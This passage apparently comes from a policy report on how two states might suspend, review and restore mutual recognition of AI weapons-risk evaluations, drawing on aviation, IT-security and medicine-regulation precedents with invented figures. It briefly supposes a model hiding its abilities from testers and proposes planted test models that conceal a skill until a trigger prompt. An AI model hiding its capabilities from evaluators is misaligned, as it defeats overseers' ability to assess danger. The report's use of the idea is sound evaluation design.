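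Britain's access depends on the companies' goodwill, so if the report is right, Washington could limit that access without passing a law or breaking a treaty. The report doesn't link the request to a dispute over a test, which suggests that a recognising state can lose access even if it has criticised nobody. A state that had just called an American assessment deficient would have more reason to worry. The reversal let the companies share again, but it gave Britain no right to the models.

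The invented figures used earlier give a rough idea of what State B could lose. If it normally receives models four weeks before release and needs four weeks to test them, losing early access would let a dangerous model do 80 units of harm before testing ends. With 5% of models dangerous and a test that catches 80% of those, the average loss is 3.2 units per model, or about 38 units a year for 12 models. Keeping Model M off the market at a 30% chance of danger saves a net 5 units a week, so a year without early access would cancel the benefit of almost eight weeks of that restriction.

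Boeing gave EASA more than 500 documents and met its experts two or three times a week because it wanted to sell aircraft in Europe. A developer might cooperate with a large State B for the same reason, even against its own government's wishes, but it could leave a small market instead. The aviation agreement published by the FAA requires each side to help the other's agency gain "unimpeded access" to the companies under its own oversight, and to share accident data on request. An AI agreement needs a similar duty, which should continue during a suspension. Otherwise, State A could respond to an unwelcome finding by denying State B the access and data it needs to make further findings.

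If the developer is based in a third country, State A may be unable to keep that promise. The agreement should then require State A to issue findings only on models whose developers have agreed by contract to give both states access. This would exclude some important models, but a finding that State B can never check is much less useful to it.

### Ways to lower the cost

State B could first suspend recognition without assigning fault. In its notice, it would state that the certified version of Model M now scores 55, above the threshold of 50, and that an inquiry will establish why the first score was lower. When EASA grounded the MAX, it likewise cited the similarities between two crashes rather than the FAA's competence.

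Automatic triggers would go further by removing the decision from politicians. If the agreement suspends a finding whenever the score exceeds the threshold, State A can tell its public that the rules took effect, and State B can't quietly spare a powerful ally. But a trigger can be no more accurate than the test it relies on. In the earlier example of 1,000 certified models, a trigger based on State B's one test would cause 135 suspensions, 95 of them unjustified. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy also had to flag the model, about 42 suspensions would remain, about ten of them unjustified. The second test would also wrongly clear eight of the 40 dangerous models the first had caught.

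Another weakness of triggers is that a state can avoid them by not testing. State B might put off testing a popular model or one from an important ally. The agreement could prevent this by fixing test dates in advance and letting a third state's laboratory choose some of the models.

A joint announcement makes it look less as if a foreign government has caught State A out. If both governments report the new score and the restriction on the same day, third states can see that State A is helping to correct the problem and have less reason to doubt its other findings. However, State A could delay the announcement by arguing over every sentence. State B should offer a draft and a deadline of perhaps two days, then publish alone if necessary. Even a two-day deadline would have been too slow for the Boeing 737 MAX, which Europe grounded two days after the second crash.

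Private notice works better for criticism of the laboratory than for warnings about the model. EASA had already grounded the aircraft when it wrote to the FAA about its plans, five months before Ky discussed the conditions in Parliament. By the earlier figures, the average harm during a week of private talks is six times as high if Model M stays on sale as it is once State B has restricted it. Private talks are therefore reasonable only after people have been protected.

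Telling only State A about the deficiency also creates problems, because State A could warn the developer or rush to defend its laboratory. Other states that recognise the certificate would unknowingly rely on a doubtful assessment. State B should confidentially warn those states' security officials when it tells State A, and set a date for the public notice.

### Whether gentle wording hides real failures

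Critics could object that this politeness protects governments at the public's expense, and the MAX case partly supports them. EASA had trusted the FAA more and more in the years before the crashes, and smooth cooperation gave neither agency much reason to look for weaknesses in the other. A regulator that seems too accommodating can also lose trust at home. When EASA prepared to clear the MAX after 20 months of independent work, a French victims' group still called the decision "premature, inappropriate and even dangerous".

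A review can make specific findings without assigning blame. The multinational review had no mandate to assign fault, yet it plainly described the FAA's ignorance of MCAS and the pressure on Boeing's staff. The Mexican downgrade had far harsher effects, but the public could learn little from the published category about what the regulator had done wrong.

Critics are also right that recognition means little if no partner ever suspends it. Suppose one laboratory in five is poor, and partners would suspend a poor laboratory within five years 60% of the time and a good one 5% of the time. A clean five-year record then lowers the chance that a laboratory is poor from 20% to about 10%. If partners never suspend anyone, the chance stays at 20% despite the clean record. Europe's continued recognition of the Philippines is informative partly because Europe was willing to withdraw recognition from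 Georgia.

Suspensions without fault could also weaken that signal if outdated methods led to them equally often at good and poor laboratories. The agreement should therefore require two records. The first would list suspended findings with their scores and dates, without comment on the laboratory. The second would give the inquiry's conclusions about what the laboratory did, what it could have done with the methods available at the time, and whether it reported the problem itself. State B can use neutral language when it announces a suspension, but it should have to publish the inquiry's conclusions by a fixed date, leaving out only what would help someone build a weapon. State A can publish a reply alongside any conclusion it disputes.

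## Restoring recognition

The draft clause lets State B continue a suspension beyond 180 days if a joint test confirms the danger, but sets no conditions for ending the suspension after that. State A needs to know what its laboratory must do to regain recognition, and State B needs a way to check that the laboratory has done it. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and IT products have procedures for both. Similar procedures may work for weapons-risk findings, but this is an inference from those fields.

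### Repairs that fit the cause

Under the Common Criteria arrangement for IT security, the process for updating a certificate depends on what has changed. According to CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), a rulebook from the arrangement's technical board, a developer that makes a small change to a certified product analyses the effect itself, and the certifying authority can then extend the certificate to the new version. A change with a major effect on security needs an independent evaluation and a new certificate. If the product is the same but attack methods have improved, the original laboratory re-assesses it, mostly by repeating the search for vulnerabilities. Sweden uses a February 2024 revision of these rules, according to FMV's *EP-003* (2025).

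Re-assessment is the right repair if elicitation improved after State A's test. The laboratory would learn the newer methods and use them to retest Model M and the other models it certified at about the same time. But the arrangement's rule on failed re-assessments would have to change. Under the current rule, the original certificate stays valid alongside the lower level of resistance if the result is public, but moves to an archive and no longer counts if the result is private. For weapons risk, a failed re-assessment should end the finding whether or not the result is public, because a public warning alone would not stop attackers from using the model.

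If the developer's updates caused the problem, the developer fixes it with version control. It gives every release its own number and hash, tells both states before serving it, and applies for a new certificate when the model changes. Accepting small changes without checking the developer's claims would be risky. The CCDB warns that even a bug fix has no predictable effect on the assurance behind a certificate, and the effect of further training is at least as hard to predict.

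Small changes also add up. Suppose the developer updates Model M every month, each update adds 0.8 points, and the two states ignore any rise below 2 points. Nine updates would add about 7 points without a single retest. IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*, a guide to the Japanese IT-security scheme, therefore tells developers to check the total change since certification as well as the latest one. But a 100-task test can't reliably detect even a 7-point rise. The draft clause is safer because any such update ends the finding, whatever the score.

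Poor testing calls for retraining and an outside audit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, has long dealt with companies whose data it no longer trusts. FDA's *Points to Consider for Internal Reviews and Corrective Action Operating Plans* (1991) describes how such a company can show that its data are valid. The company also writes a corrective action operating plan, which the FDA defines as the company's commitment, procedures, actions and controls for ensuring data integrity. A plan for State A's laboratory might require staff to read a sample of raw answers before reporting any score, and to try each protocol first on a model whose abilities they already know. A different laboratory should do the retests, because the original one could repeat its mistake.

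Retraining would help less if Model M hid its abilities. The laboratory would then need tests that a model is less likely to recognise.

None of these repairs restores the old finding on Model M, because the certified version now scores 55. The developer can strengthen the safeguards and apply for a new finding, which should give the score with and without the safeguards.

### How existing agreements end a suspension

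Under the 1998 *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, a laboratory's suspension ends when the two sides agree on its future status. The laboratory may correct its faults, but the agreement does not specify which corrections are enough. A laboratory that has been removed from the list must reapply as a new candidate. The other side has 60 days to accept or oppose it, and can take another 30 days to verify the laboratory's evidence. It can keep the laboratory off the list by documenting doubts about its competence.

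The same agreement's rules for new partners are a better model. Each field begins with a confidence-building phase of fixed length, and full recognition follows unless one side documents that the conditions have not been met. If State A and State B applied this rule to a suspension, recognition would return on a set date unless State B could show which condition State A's laboratory had failed to meet.

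The transatlantic aviation agreement lets the two sides restore recognition much more quickly. They can end a suspension immediately by exchanging letters, and the side that gave notice can withdraw it at any time in the 30 days before the suspension takes effect. This works well when the dispute was a misunderstanding. But the agreement doesn't require evidence that the problem has been fixed, so two ministers could restore recognition of a laboratory that is still faulty.

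Common Criteria members rely on assessments by one another's experts. A certification body has six months to correct the shortcomings the assessors find. For an AI testing laboratory, six months is enough to rewrite a protocol and retrain staff, though developers may release several new models in the meantime.

### Examining a certification body

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *Operating Procedures* (2004) describe how assessors from other members examine a new certification body. In a "shadow certification", the assessors follow the body's staff at work. Each assessor needs at least two years' experience as a certifier and must know how their own country accredits testing laboratories. The team first studies the body's written policies and procedures, then spends two weeks on site.

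A similar visit would suit State A's laboratory. The assessors could watch it test a model from start to finish, then pick old logs at random and re-mark the answers in them. This should expose a fault such as blank answers, which they could easily miss if they only reviewed the written protocol.

Existing member bodies undergo similar checks called voluntary periodic assessments. These need the assessed body's consent, which is a serious weakness because a body with something to hide has the most reason to refuse or delay. Joint audits under the 1998 agreement likewise need both sides' consent. The European Commission has more power inside the EU. *Article 37* of the AI Act lets it investigate a laboratory it has doubts about and requires the national authority to hand over the relevant information on request.

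State A is unlikely to give a foreign government that much power, but it could consent to visits in advance. Under the FAA's agreement with Europe, each side's agency can already take part in the other's internal quality inspections, on terms set out in the annexes. An AI agreement could allow one visit a year and another after any suspension. If State A refused a visit, the suspension would continue.

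### The look-back review

A look-back review re-examines the earlier findings of a body whose work has come into doubt. One of the largest recent examples concerned Synapse Labs, an Indian company that ran studies to show that generic medicines release the same amount of active substance in the body as the originals. Inspectors found irregular data and inadequate records. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) opened a review in July 2023 at Spain's request. The review covered more than 400 medicines, according to ECA Academy's *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*.

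According to EMA's *Synapse*, the agency's experts recommended suspending most of the medicines because reliable data were missing or insufficient. A small number stayed on sale because other evidence supported them. The agency had no evidence that any of the medicines was harmful or ineffective, but required companies to supply new data before a suspension could end. The binding decision came in May 2024, ten months after the review began.

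Weapons-risk findings could follow the same principle. If another laboratory has independently tested a model and found no serious uplift, State B can keep the model on sale while reviewing State A's work. If State A's doubtful test is the only evidence, the developer should have to obtain a new test.

A laboratory should not decide alone how many of its findings are in doubt. FDA slides on the question "How far back does bad data go?" describe a site that reviewed its own records after an inspection. The FDA concluded that the site had not established which products were affected or whether their results were valid. Outside reviewers need the original files, which a suspended laboratory might lose or destroy. The EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the national authority to ensure that someone keeps a suspended laboratory's files and that other member states' authorities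 can see them on request.

### How many findings to retest

Reviewers should read all the logs, but State B may be able to retest only a sample of the models at first. Suppose a laboratory has issued 20 certificates, three of them unsound, and State B retests *n* at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the three is

(20 − *n*)(19 − *n*)(18 − *n*) / (20 × 19 × 18).

State B has about a 60% chance of including at least one unsound certificate with five retests, and an 89% chance with ten. The last column of the table assumes that a retest identifies an unsound certificate only 80% of the time.

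| Certificates retested | Sample includes at least one unsound certificate | Sample includes all three | Retests expose at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 89% | 11% | 80% |
| 15 | 99% | 40% | 94% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Retesting a sample of certificates can reveal a problem but can easily miss some cases of it. Once State B confirms one unsound certificate, it should retest every other certificate that the same fault could have affected. Even if every certificate in the sample passes, others may be unsound. If three of the 20 certificates were unsound and State B retested a sample of ten, all ten would pass about 11% of the time, even if retests never made mistakes. State B therefore could not confidently rule out three unsound certificates among the ten it had not retested.

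State B needs fewer retests if it knows which models are more likely to have unsound certificates. Suppose all three unsound certificates belong to the ten models with the highest original scores, because a modest underestimate matters most near the threshold. Five retests chosen at random from those ten have a 92% chance of including at least one unsound certificate, which is slightly higher than the chance with ten retests chosen at random from all 20.

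But ranking models by score can fail badly if the fault lowered the scores. A setting that turned answers into blanks would push the most capable models towards the bottom of the list, and State B would find nothing by starting at the top. In that case it should start with the models most likely to trigger the fault, such as those that reason at length before answering.

Targeted retests are therefore best when investigators understand the cause of the errors. Otherwise, random retests are best, and only random retests give a fair estimate of how common the errors are. With only five retests, State B could take three models from the top ten and two from the bottom ten. The sample would then have a 71% chance of including an unsound certificate if all three unsound certificates were in the top ten, and a 53% chance if all three were in the bottom ten. State B should choose the models itself,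 without telling the laboratory in advance which ones it will retest.

### Returning in stages

The retraining may have worked, but State B can't know until the laboratory tests new models. For a time, both states' laboratories could test the same models in parallel, with State B relying only on its own results. Each laboratory would send the other a hash of its score before either revealed the number, so neither could adjust its result to match the other's.

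Suppose there is a 30% chance that State A's laboratory is still unreliable. Suppose also that an unreliable laboratory gets a seriously wrong result for one model in four, and a reliable one for one in 20. If State B's own results are correct, five models in a row on which the two states' results agree lower the chance that the laboratory is unreliable to about 12%, and ten lower it to about 4%. At two models a month, testing ten would take five months.

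Requiring ten perfect results would be harsh, because a good laboratory would fail 40% of the time. If State B allowed one serious error, 91% of good laboratories would pass, but so would 24% of unreliable ones. Investigating the first disagreement would be better, since State B's own laboratory may be wrong.

State B could meanwhile accept some results without a parallel test. State A's original method scored Model M 24 points too low. If the laboratory still underscored models by that much, a model it scored at 25 or less would have a correct score below the threshold of 50. State B could recognise those low scores first and keep retesting the rest. This would not be safe after a fault like the blank answers, which can lower a model's score by far more than 24 points. State B could also restore recognition one field at a time, starting with cyber findings if only the biological protocol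 was faulty.

Expiry dates limit the harm if State B restores recognition too soon. In the earlier example, improving methods raised a model's score by about 0.9 points a month. If *s* is the score and *m* is the margin of error, a finding could last

(50 − *s* − *m*) / 0.9 months.

With 100 tasks, a score of 31 has a margin of about 9 points, which gives 11 months. A score of 38 gives less than three months. The draft clause would still limit the 11 months to six. A returning laboratory might have a three-month limit for its first year. The formula assumes steady progress, so a sudden advance in elicitation should prompt an earlier retest.

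In Japan, an IT product that passes re-assessment normally gets a new five-year term, starting when the re-assessment finishes, if the developer has agreed to publish the report. According to the IPA, the developer must apply at least three months before the old certificate expires. An AI agreement should have a similar deadline, so that a safe model does not end up without a certificate because a laboratory is busy.

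### Suspensions that last too long or end too soon

Some suspensions set no clear conditions for restoring recognition. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* names three Chinese laboratories that, in several instances, copied results from other studies or created false or otherwise invalid data. The agency will reject all study data from each laboratory until it "adequately addresses these issues". The public notice gives no end date and does not define an adequate response. Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) dates the notice to 25 June 2026. According to the FDA, two of the laboratories had received warning letters in September 2024 over failures of oversight and animal care.

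A harsh response to fabricated data is reasonable, but the agency has used a clearer process for lifting restrictions elsewhere. FDA's *AIP Procedures* contains a model letter for notifying a company that it has substantially carried out its corrective plan, that an inspection appears to confirm this, and that FDA will resume scientific review of its applications. The company can tell in advance what it has to do to receive such a letter.

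Regaining recognition can be slow even when the requirements are known. *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the US aviation regulator downgraded Thailand in 2015 over a shortage of technical officers and problems with certification for hazardous goods. The regulator restored the top rating in April 2025. Its reassessment began only in November 2024 and produced 36 findings for Thailand to correct, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade*. An AI laboratory would probably not survive a decade without recognition, because its specialists would leave for other employers.

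State B may also want to delay restoring recognition if its own developers gain from State A's absence. The default return date would help prevent this, and State B should have to renew its objection every 90 days with new evidence that a named condition remains unmet. If the two states disagreed about that evidence, a third state's laboratory could decide.

State B may also face pressure to restore recognition. State A might, for example, offer to drop a tariff if State B does so before a summit. To make such a deal harder, State B can publish its conditions for restoring recognition when it suspends it, much as Europe's aviation regulator set four conditions for the return of the 737 MAX. State B's laboratory, rather than its trade ministry, should then report whether State A has met each condition.

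A government may still decide that good relations with an ally are worth some extra risk, but it should do so openly and without changing the technical conclusion. In the Synapse case, national authorities could postpone the suspension of a critical medicine for up to two years without pretending that the original studies were sound, although companies had to supply the missing data within one year. The comparison is imperfect, because patients who take a doubtful medicine also get its benefits, while the victims of a weapon get nothing from Model M. Any such exception for an AI model should therefore be much shorter and limited to identified users, such as hospitals.

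### Evidence of success while methods improve

If no weapons attempts are detected in the months after recognition is restored, that is only weak evidence that the laboratory has improved. If a dangerous model led to one detected attempt every ten years on average, about 95% of six-month periods would pass without one. State B would therefore see almost the same record whether or not the laboratory had improved.

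The laboratory's scores are better evidence, but State B has to set the standard in advance. If State A's laboratory had to match the newest method on the day it was judged, it could keep improving and never pass. The two states could instead agree on a list of documented methods 90 days before the parallel tests and hold both laboratories to it.

Testing ten models on 100 tasks each is enough to show whether a large gap remains. If scores are near 50 and the laboratories' results are treated as independent, the difference between their scores on one model has a standard error of about 7 points. Averaging over ten models reduces it to about 2.2 points. If State A's laboratory scored 1 point lower than State B's on average, the 95% interval would run from about 5 points lower to 3 points higher, which would rule out an average shortfall anywhere near the original 24 points.

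Two laboratories can agree and both be wrong, especially if they use the same methods. State B, or preferably a third state, should therefore add a few models with known abilities, including one trained to hide a harmless skill until it receives a particular prompt. Finding the skill without knowing the prompt is stronger evidence that a laboratory's tests work than agreement with its partner.

After it passes, the laboratory also has to keep up with new elicitation techniques. State B could choose a newly published technique and check how long State A's laboratory takes to try it on the certified models closest to the threshold. If the agreed limit were 30 days and the laboratory took six months, State B should make the laboratory's findings expire sooner, even if every score it had reported so far was accurate.
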